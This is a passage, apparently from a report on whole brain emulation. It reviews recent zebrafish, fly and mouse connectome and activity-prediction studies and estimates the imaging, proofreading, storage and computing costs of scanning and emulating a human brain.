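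Immer and colleagues trained a neural network for this task directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. They used 70 per cent of the recording, covering eight of the nine conditions, and kept the ninth to test the network on something new. When it had only a short stretch of past activity to work from, the network beat methods that first extract each neuron's activity, but it did only about as well as they did when it had more. In the ninth condition, it predicted the next moment better than moments further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help.

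These are early results, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still describes accurate prediction as a challenge. The recording captures only about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fish's fastest neurons. The network also uses no information about wiring, so even with perfect predictions it would be a simulation, not an emulation.

The same fish's connectome should make the dataset much more useful. It was about a year away, according to the survey's September 2025 estimate. Researchers could then build one model with the wiring and one without, and measure how much the wiring improves the predictions. That would test fairly directly how much function they can infer from structure, but the test would be incomplete because the recording is passive.

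Vishwanathan and colleagues tried something similar in a small part of the fish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. They mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses and built a very simple model, in which a neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of its inputs. They took the weights from the map, so a partner that supplied 20 of a neuron's 200 synapses got a weight of 0.1. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

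One animal's wiring could predict activity in other animals, which is encouraging. But the researchers also used earlier findings about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and keeping the eyes steady is simpler than hunting or learning.

A larval zebrafish's brain develops so quickly that a few hours can make a difference, and there isn't time to perturb all 100,000 neurons one by one before the larva grows up. Recording is getting faster, though. Wang and colleagues (2023) measured voltage in a quarter to a third of the brain more than 200 times a second, but so far in only one fish.

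### A cubic millimetre of mouse

MICrONS, a research consortium that began in 2016 with funding from the US intelligence agency IARPA, has done the most ambitious work of this kind in a mammal. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, in fourteen 80-minute sessions over six days. They then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes. The results, published in 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

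Software found those synapses, and people still need to check most of the wiring. By January 2025 they had corrected the axons (the long output fibres) of about 1,700 neurons, which confirmed more than 500,000 connections. The whole volume is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain.

The best predictions of activity in the mouse visual cortex use no wiring data. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons while mice watched natural films. The network also received each mouse's running speed and pupil position, which affect activity in the visual cortex. Its central part was shared across eight mice. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept that part fixed and retrained only the parts that handle the network's inputs and outputs. This gave more accurate predictions than training a separate network from scratch for each mouse.

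Researchers scored the network by how closely its predictions correlated with real neurons' responses to films not used in its training, allowing for variation in a real neuron's responses to the same film. The artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same edge directions and positions in the visual field as the real neurons they represented.

Sharing data between animals therefore worked in mice, though it had failed in zebrafish. The difference may be the amount of data, since the mouse recordings were more than seven times as long. The success in mice suggests that visual cortex follows similar rules in different mice, so researchers might be able to learn those rules once and reuse them. But the network learned only to predict responses to films. Nobody knows whether it would react correctly if someone silenced a tenth of its neurons, as a good emulation should.

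Many neurons in a cube of cortex exchange signals with distant parts of the brain, through fibres that are cut off at the cube's edges. Modellers therefore also have to invent the missing input, which they don't have to do for connections within a whole fly brain. The Blue Brain Project had to inject artificial signals into its model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex to stand in for the rest of the brain.

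### How much detail is enough?

Researchers still disagree about which biological details an emulation needs. Results from flies and zebrafish favour simple models, since models with only the wiring and crude neurons could predict quite a lot. Other results favour more detail. The worm relies heavily on neuropeptides, lasting memories need new proteins, and Suthard and colleagues (2024) found that astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell, act together with neurons when a mouse recalls a fear.

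Richard Jones takes the most pessimistic view, that a model would have to go down to molecules. If he means that a computer would have to follow every molecule, the project looks hopeless. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the best machines, but an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open, and a whole brain contains vast numbers of channels.

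But a model can take molecules into account without simulating them. If a synapse contains a lot of one receptor, the modeller can give that synapse a slower or stronger response and then ignore the individual receptors. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* expects atomic simulations to help mainly indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models. The extra work is then in scanning, because the microscope has to identify molecules as well as shapes.

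This would still be a big job, because researchers can now label about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded tissue, while studies of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 peptides, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. Nobody knows how many of these peptides matter enough to measure.

Small animals are the best place to test which biological details matter. With a working model of a fly, researchers could remove gap junctions, neuropeptides or cell types one at a time and see how its behavior changes. If a simulated fly with simple neurons behaved and learned normally, Jones's view would look much weaker. That wouldn't refute it for humans, since human neurons might depend on details that fly neurons don't. Worms are an even less reliable guide, because many of their neurons respond gradually and never fire spikes.

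### Why a mouse would be more informative

A fly emulation could succeed mostly through direct measurement. Researchers can breed flies in which they control or record almost any type of neuron, so they could keep filling gaps until the model worked. They can't do this in a mouse, because brain tissue scatters light, which limits single-cell imaging to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or just over 1 per cent of the mouse brain. To emulate the whole brain, researchers will have to infer the rest from structure and molecules, as they would in a human.

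This is the best argument for Bostrom's view that a mouse would allow a much better estimate than an insect. Success with a mouse would also show that the scanning and tracing methods can handle long, branching mammalian neurons, which are much harder for software to follow than a fly's.

"Precise" still seems too strong. Primate brains differ from mouse brains in more than size. Wildenberg and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in monkey cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than their counterparts in mice. A mouse emulation could show whether a model can find its way around, form memories and interact with other mice, but not whether it can follow an argument or speak a language. It would probably give a good estimate of the equipment and labour a human emulation needs, but weaker evidence about whether that emulation would think like a human.

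Success with an insect seems to justify "a decent guess" about the human brain only if the emulated fly can learn. A fly with working plasticity would greatly narrow the range of plausible models, but one with only reflexes would leave the human estimate dependent on untested learning rules.

Estimating how hard human emulation will be is also different from estimating when it will arrive. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom notes that how much warning we get before human emulation depends on the order in which scanning, translation and computing mature. If translation comes last, a working fly emulation might appear when human scans and suitable computers already exist, and a human emulation could follow quickly. If scanning comes last, the wait could be long even after someone has emulated a mouse.

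### A useful worker and a particular person

An emulation could forget its childhood and still be a good engineer, but it would need most of what an educated adult knows, including a language. Success with an insect shows least about whether an emulation would keep this knowledge. Genes lay out much of a fly's feeding circuit, so a model can treat neurons of the same type alike and still get the behaviour right. A person's French or algebra depends on changes that experience made to particular synapses, and a model that used average values for each cell type would erase those changes.

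A worker also has to keep learning. An emulation with fixed synapses might answer questions or finish a short task, as people with severe amnesia can still talk and reason, but it couldn't master a new field or remember last week's experiments. Its plasticity would have to remain stable for months to do those things. It wouldn't have to match the original's exactly, because an emulation that learns a little differently from the person scanned may still be a useful worker.

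Preserving a person is much more demanding. The scan would have to capture individual memories and personality, and slightly wrong learning rules could slowly turn the emulation into somebody else. Some researchers think a faithful emulation also needs a close copy of the original body, because people tune their movements to their own limbs and hormones constantly affect their moods and drives. Others, including Andrew McKenzie, reply that people lose limbs, organs and senses without becoming someone else, so a body that provides reasonable inputs and outputs should be enough.

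Small animals could provide a modest test of whether an emulation preserves an individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that persist for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could measure which way a fly tends to turn, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation tends to turn the same way.

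## What would it take to scan a human brain?

The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the images in 2024. The sample contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, people had fully proofread only 104 of them. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times the volume.

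To keep a particular person's knowledge, an emulation would need a scan of their whole brain at this level of detail. Fixing, cutting, imaging and tracing all work on small samples. Until recently, the main obstacle seemed to be the labour of proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing mistakes. Software is now reducing that labour so quickly that the microscopes may soon cost more than the proofreaders.

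### Fixing and cutting

Brain tissue starts to decay soon after death, so technicians pump fixative through an animal's blood vessels as it dies. For electron microscopy, they then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. The stain has to reach all of the tissue, which is harder in a large piece. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the summary of a Harvard project on the mouse brain, lists whole-brain staining among the techniques that still need to improve.

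Labs get reliable results from tissue about a millimetre thick, so they would have to cut a human brain into well over a hundred slabs. Smooth cuts are harder to make in bigger brains, and any tissue lost at a cut leaves a gap in every fibre that crosses it. The team that mapped the male fly had the same problem on a small scale, and used a generative AI model to fill in the narrow gaps between blocks so that the software could trace across them, as described in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A human brain would have far more of these gaps, and filling one in incorrectly could connect an axon to the wrong neuron.

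### Electrons, light and X-rays

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the thinnest axons are about 50. To trace these axons, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 20 nanometres, the thinnest axons are only two or three voxels across.

Electron microscopes can easily show this much detail. Some send electrons through slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million a second once sample changes and downtime are included. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million.

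Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by embedding the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which moves the details far enough apart to see. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used this approach to trace neurons in the mouse brain. Their method, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold in every direction. It shows details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth, and the team could follow even the finest axons.

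LICONN can also show molecules in the same tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and others that reveal gap junctions between astrocytes. They also trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the shapes alone, and its predictions were accurate on images it hadn't seen. If that works more widely, technicians could stain a sample of the brain for a given protein and infer where it is in the rest.

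X-rays penetrate several cubic millimetres of tissue, so they would greatly reduce the amount of cutting. Bosch and colleagues used them to image individual synapses in 2023. But intense X-rays damage tissue, and the work needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users. The SYNAPSE consortium aims to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. Such a scan would need 27,000 times fewer voxels than one at 10 nanometres, but it wouldn't show thin axons. It might still help align blocks that other microscopes image in more detail.

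The table compares the three methods, based on figures in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 10 nm or finer | about 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | about 30–40 nm |
| Tissue imaged by one microscope in a year | 3–6 mm³ at 10 nm | about 1.3 mm³ | no comparable figure |
| Molecular information | very little | about 20 proteins, over several rounds | little so far |
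| Main obstacle | cost of machines and thin slicing | slow imaging and small samples | access to synchrotrons, radiation damage |

### How long the imaging would take

At 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels. For a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres and a microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second:

1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^21 voxels

1.2 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years

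A scan of a whole human brain would have as many pixels as a photograph of the Earth's entire surface with pixels about 0.65 millimetres wide. Finishing the scan in ten years would require 19,000 of the fastest electron microscopes running day and night. Only a handful of facilities in the world have a few of them.

The same calculation for a mouse brain gives about 80 microscope-years, or four years for 20 machines. This is a projection, and nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, though people sometimes cite the figure as if somebody had.

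The answer is very sensitive to the size of the voxels and the choice of microscope.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 10 nm voxels | about 190,000 |
| Electron microscope, 20 nm voxels | about 24,000 |
| LICONN at its demonstrated speed | about 900,000 |
| LICONN with much faster optics | about 16,000 |

Doubling the width of the voxels cuts their number by a factor of eight. But software may not be able to trace the thinnest axons at that resolution, since coarser images usually lead to more mistakes to correct.

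LICONN is slow because Tavakoli and colleagues used a standard microscope, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph it all at once, can collect voxels about 56 times as fast, but existing ones don't resolve enough detail for this work. The figure of 16,000 assumes that somebody can combine light-sheet speed with LICONN's resolution, which nobody has done.

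The estimate also covers only one pass through the tissue. Technicians can see only a few labels at a time, so for each further group of proteins they have to wash the tissue, stain it again and take another set of images. Four rounds would raise the total to about 64,000 microscope-years. They would also have to choose the proteins carefully in advance, because a person has no second brain to scan if they leave out something important.

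Even so, the light microscopes look more promising because they are much simpler and cheaper. The faster ones don't exist yet, but a project with 1,600 of them could finish in ten years.

Handling the tissue would itself be a large job. Expanding a human brain 16-fold in every direction would increase its volume about 4,100 times, from 1.2 litres of tissue to roughly 5 cubic metres of gel. Labs usually expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so they would have to keep thousands of broad, fragile sheets in order. A grant abstract on HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, describes a project to expand pieces larger than a cubic millimetre at LICONN's resolution, which it says is about ten times the current state of the art. Any plan that starts from millimetre blocks therefore depends on that project, or one like it, succeeding.

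### Why tracing needs so much correction

Tracing software can be very accurate and still get most long axons wrong. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software has a chance p of losing the axon at each image, its chance of following it through n images without a mistake is:

(1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn)

If a method for tracing axons makes one mistake in every 100,000 images, it has a 61 per cent chance of following an axon for a millimetre without error, but only a 0.7 per cent chance of following it for a centimetre. Some human axons are much longer than that, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

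The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins different neurons into one. Proofreaders look for both by examining the traced shapes and checking the original images wherever a shape seems wrong.

Proofreading the female fly's brain took an estimated 33 years of work, according to Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to about half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons take much longer. In the MICrONS sample of mouse cortex, proofreading just the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average should be lower. Even at the fly's rate of half an hour per neuron, proofreading a human brain would take 43 billion hours, a year's work for more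 than 21 million people.

### Software that corrects its own mistakes

Proofreaders' past corrections are useful training data. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on proofreaders' corrections to the male fly's connectome. They estimate that it could deliver 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure for 20 per cent of the cost. The system also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person about four years, but this raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points.

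Other tools save less. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports that its method, which needs no training of its own, cuts manual proofreading time by about a third.

Google's PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint, would make a much larger difference. The software generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a separate model to identify which results have plausible shapes over a wider area. The preprint reports an 84-fold increase in the tissue a project can proofread in an hour, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres. That result comes from particularly good electron microscope images of mouse tissue, and nobody knows yet whether the software does as well on poorer images, on expanded tissue or on human neurons.

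### Barcodes for neurons

Another approach is to label each neuron so that software doesn't have to follow it through every image. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is developing a system called PRISM that does this with proteins. A virus carries genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Technicians stain the tissue in several rounds to read the combinations. If two fragments on opposite sides of a damaged slice have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

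With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 possible barcodes, or about 34 million. About 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode, but most would be too far apart to confuse. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to. Software could use their positions to tell many of these apart.

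Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses that doctors could inject into a vein reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. The proteins also have to spread along the whole axon, because an unlabelled tip is no easier to identify than before. Neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need the gene treatment well before death. Barcodes of this kind couldn't help to trace an already preserved brain.

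### From a mouse's price to a human's

Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 study by the British medical charity, examined how to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, it put the imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. E11 Bio, adapting the same plan, adds $800 million for aligning the images and making the first automatic tracing. (The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites the same study for a vaguer proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion".)

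Asimov Press argues that a project using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

PATHFINDER's reported speed makes the proofreading part of this claim believable. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, proofreading 500 cubic millimetres of mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost around $75 million if proofreaders earn $10 an hour. At the older speed, 84 times slower, it would cost about $6 billion. That is close to the bottom of Wellcome's range, so the two sets of figures are fairly consistent.

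But that leaves only $25 million for everything else. Imaging would have to cost about a tenth of what Wellcome expected, and the $800 million for alignment and tracing would have to fall to almost nothing. Barcodes could reduce the proofreading further. The $100 million estimate seems possible, but no team has yet used all three advances together on a large piece of brain. PATHFINDER's results come from electron microscopy, whereas the savings on imaging depend on light microscopes.

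A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The next table simply multiplies the mouse figures by that amount.

| Item | Mouse | Human at the same price per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, Wellcome plan | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading, Wellcome plan | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed | about $75 million | about $180 billion |
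| Whole project, Asimov Press | about $100 million | about $240 billion |

These human figures are rough. Human tissue has about half as many neurons per cubic millimetre, which should reduce the proofreading, but the neurons are larger. A project on this scale would also improve its equipment as it went.

Still, the table shows that imaging may have replaced proofreading as the main cost. Under Wellcome's plan, no plausible budget would cover proofreading a human brain, and imaging would cost far less. If PATHFINDER's speed holds up, imaging by electron microscope costs several times as much as proofreading. Better software can do little to lower the cost of imaging, except by tracing neurons accurately in coarser images.

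Adjusted for inflation, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues project that it will fall towards about $1 by 2030. A human connectome would then cost somewhat less than $100 billion, their threshold budget. A mouse connectome would meet their $1 billion threshold at about $14 per neuron.

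The projection for 2030 looks optimistic. The cost took about four decades to fall 165-fold, and it would now have to fall another 100-fold in about five years. PATHFINDER could account for much of that drop. But even if tracing and proofreading were free, imaging a human brain with electron microscopes at Wellcome's prices would cost $6 to $8 per neuron, so reaching $1 also depends on cheaper microscopes.

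### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, a human brain scanned at 10 nanometres would produce about 2.4 zettabytes of images, or 2.4 billion terabytes. By one estimate, that is around 15 per cent of the world's digital storage in 2025. A mouse brain would need about one exabyte, which is a thousandth of a zettabyte. The figure for the mouse in Wellcome's plan is half that, which is consistent with one byte per voxel.

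In 2024 Li and colleagues showed that software can compress such images 128-fold and still trace the neurons correctly. This would reduce a human scan to about 19 exabytes, enough to fill several large data centres. Backup copies would double or triple that. But compression discards fine details inside the cells, and nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs, so a cautious team would want to keep more than the minimum for the first few brains.

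The images also have to travel from the microscopes to storage. Scanning a human brain in one year would require a network that carries about 600 terabits a second without compression, or 18,000 if the microscopes recorded 30 colours to identify molecules. Google has already built networks inside its data centres that carry up to 13,000 terabits a second. With compression, the network would need to carry only about 5 terabits a second for plain images and 140 for 30 colours. Storage and networking would be expensive, but existing technology can come close to providing both, which isn't true of the microscopes.

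### Work on the mouse brain

No project has yet mapped a whole mouse brain down to its synapses. The main US effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health expects to run for ten years. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects* lists the programme's first eleven grants, several of which are for electron microscopy of the mouse brain.

The Harvard project in this programme aims to image 10 cubic millimetres, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The Allen Institute is also mapping 10 cubic millimetres, according to its *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*. Its grant runs until August 2028, according to NIH records. Each sample would be ten times as large as the MICrONS sample but only about a fiftieth of the mouse brain. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes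 a project with plans to progress to the mouse as well.

Funding for this work has been unreliable. In 2025 several US connectome teams lost federal money when the government cut grants to Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The researchers sought temporary support from the university and considered moving their grant elsewhere. The grant programme has continued, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists deadlines of July 2026 and February 2027 for new proposals on faster mapping methods.

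In the 2024 financial year, the awards to Harvard and the Allen Institute totaled about $9 million. Even the $100 million plan for a whole mouse brain would cost about $20 million a year.

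## How much computing would a human emulation need?

Nobody can say exactly, because nobody knows how much biological detail a human emulation has to include. The 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. (A FLOP is a single operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, and FLOP/s is how many of these a computer performs each second.)

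Most of that range comes from the choice of level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a network of spiking neurons would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts 10^22, and one that also tracks chemical concentrations 10^25. Even these levels, which most participants in their workshop favoured, span a ten-million-fold range. For comparison, the US supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

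Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures and drew the required level of detail at random in each, centring the draws on detailed electrical models. In his simulations, an emulation that had to track the brain's proteins would probably never be feasible.

### Neurons are cheap, synapses are not

The 2025 survey estimates the computing needed for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, like the fly model by Shiu and colleagues. The other divides each neuron into five compartments governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and includes short-term changes in synaptic strength. Two to five compartments may capture much of what a neuron's branches do, but some researchers think a faithful model needs hundreds. The computing needed for each neuron would rise in proportion.

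For a mouse, the survey gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and a total of around 10^14 FLOP/s. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so the same approach gives roughly 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo that draws on the survey's data, arrives at 1.4 × 10^19 for a human, more than 100 times as much. The memo's calculations are mostly in appendices that an AI system largely wrote, so they need checking. This one adds up:

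| Part of the model | FLOP/s for each | Number in a human brain | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (five compartments) | 3.45 million | 86 billion | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 80,000 | 170 trillion | 1.4 × 10^19 |

The survey's mouse figure of 0.1 petaFLOP/s seems to leave out the synapses. At 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s each, a mouse's 70 million neurons alone would need 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s, which already accounts for the survey's figure. Its roughly 210 billion synapses, at 80,000 FLOP/s each, would need another 17 petaFLOP/s.

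The survey is inconsistent about the hardware needed to emulate a mouse brain. It says in one place that a single chip could do the arithmetic, and in another that a mouse would probably need a small cluster. The cluster estimate fits the larger figure. On that basis, a human brain needs about 800 times as much arithmetic as a mouse brain.

Simulating a synapse takes 80,000 FLOP/s because the model updates it every tenth of a millisecond, using about eight operations each time. There are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, and together they account for 98 per cent of the total computation, so simplifying the neurons would hardly reduce it.

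### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory. If that state takes up 16 bytes, the data it has to read each second comes to:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 updates = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes, or 27 exabytes

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can read about 3 terabytes a second from its 80 gigabytes of fast memory and perform about 67 trillion ordinary FLOP/s. It is much faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, the main work in running an AI model, but a brain model consists mainly of small, scattered updates. The memo's figures give very different numbers of chips depending on which of these limits applies.

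| What limits the model | H100s needed for real time |
|---|---|
| Holding the synapses in memory | 34,000 |
| Doing the arithmetic | 209,000 |
| Reading the synapses at every step | about 9 million |

The survey suggests that a system like Colossus, a cluster that xAI built with 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation. But its figure for Colossus, more than 100 exaFLOP/s, is based on the H100's speed at block multiplication. At the H100's ordinary speed, the cluster reaches 6.7 exaFLOP/s, less than half of what this model needs.

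Links between chips are a further constraint, because a neuron's targets may be spread across many chips and each spike has to reach all of them in time. Memory and links have also improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory reading speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that is about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links.

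### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of those updates are unnecessary. Human neurons in the cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps nothing reaches a given synapse. Between spikes, its variables simply decay. If a variable has the value x after one spike, its value t milliseconds later is:

x × e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets how quickly it fades. A program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike, then calculate the decay in a single step. Programmers call this event-driven simulation.

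The memo estimates that handling a spike at a synapse this way takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 800 times less than before. The total falls only 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and still need updating at every step. Even if the synapses needed no computing, the neurons would limit the reduction to 47-fold. The survey's prediction of a reduction of several orders of magnitude, even for five-compartment neurons, therefore can't be right for a human brain at these operation counts.

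Event-driven simulation also cuts the flow of data to about 11 petabytes a second, assuming the program reads and rewrites 32 bytes at every synapse a spike reaches. The memo's conclusion that reading memory is then no longer the main constraint looks optimistic, because chips are slow at fetching scattered data. By the memo's own estimate, they would reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their top reading speed. At that rate, the simulation would need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, or 36,000 to 109,000 if neurons fire three times a second.

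### How many chips would hold one emulation?

Even if a program rarely updates the synapses, it has to keep their state in memory that the chips can reach quickly. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. That is close to the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes a human brain would need at the survey's mouse figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. The memory estimate evidently includes the synapses, though the arithmetic estimate for the mouse doesn't.

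Neither of the survey's models includes the long-term plasticity that a human-level emulation needs. The memo estimates that the extra variables would double the state of each synapse to 32 bytes. The total would then be a little over 5 petabytes. A range of 3 to 5 petabytes therefore covers models without and with lasting memory:

3 × 10^15 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 37,500 H100s

5 × 10^15 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 62,500 H100s

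Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so about 10,000 to 17,000 of them could hold the same data. The El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, just enough for one emulation.

The memo's own estimate is lower, at the computing capacity of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. That estimate starts from 5 petabytes of data and assumes that programmers can compress it.

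| Compression | Memory left | H100s needed | The memo's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 |
| Shorter numbers, about 40 per cent of synapses removed | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Shorter numbers, about 70 per cent of synapses removed | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

The memo always rounds down. It also notes that the variables used for learning may need to keep their full precision, which would leave 4.5 petabytes and require about 56,000 chips.

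Removing synapses is the more doubtful step. Many synapses are weak, and a network might run much the same without them, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. A weak synapse could store part of a memory, or become strong as the emulation learns. Deleting 40 per cent of the synapses may leave a working mind that has lost some of what the person knew.

Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The memo's figure of 170 trillion may be too low for a whole brain, because it is close to the survey's best figure for the neocortex alone, 164 trillion. With 1,000 trillion synapses, an emulation that can learn would take up 32 petabytes and need 400,000 H100s.

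All these estimates cover only running an emulation. Programmers would first have to fit the model to experimental data, and the survey gives no estimate of the computing this would take, because it depends so heavily on the method.

A system might match a person's abilities using less computing if it didn't have to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing that would take. His central estimate, as the memo cites it, is 10^15 FLOP/s, about 14,000 times less than the five-compartment model needs with constant updates. This suggests that much of the biological detail may be unnecessary for thinking, but it isn't an estimate for an emulation, whose builders would still have to find out which details they could drop.

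### How many emulations could run at once?

The number of emulations that could run at once is:

number of emulations = world stock of chips × share available ÷ chips per emulation

If each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, the world could run 2,000 emulations on 40 million, or 20 if they could use only 1 per cent of the chips. The memo takes the 40 million figure from a forecast for the end of 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario. The same forecast gives 18 million for the end of 2025. If the stock has grown steadily between those dates, it stands at about 33 million in October 2026.

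| Date | H100-equivalents | Emulations using every chip | Using 1 per cent | Using 1 per cent, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 | 2 |
| October 2026 | about 33 million | about 1,650 | 16 | 5 |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 | 6 |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 | 16 |

The last column assumes 62,500 chips per emulation. None of these chip stocks is an actual count. Even a good count could mislead, because people usually measure H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. If newer chips gain speed faster than memory, the world's chips will hold fewer emulations than the table shows.

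Running many copies of one person wouldn't save much memory either. The copies would start with identical synapses, but each would need its own record of them once it began to learn.

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts, so together they would use up to about 14 megawatts before cooling. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg found that most of his scenarios required far more energy than a living brain, and a few required more than the world's electricity supply.

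These numbers depend heavily on when the first emulation arrives. In Sandberg's model, if computing is the last requirement to fall into place, a million dollars buys at most one emulation on arrival. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers have had longer to improve, and the same money might run thousands or many more. (What large numbers of copies could achieve is a separate question.)

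### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. They did so to test the computers, and neither of the two models below follows a real person's wiring.

| | Yamazaki and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain | Cerebellum | Whole brain |
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion |
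| Type of neuron | Integrate-and-fire | Integrate-and-fire |
| Hardware | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 14,012 GPUs |
| Speed | 578 times slower than real time | 65–119 times slower |

Yamazaki and colleagues based their model's cell density and pattern of connections on anatomical studies. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, with firing rates similar to those in animals.

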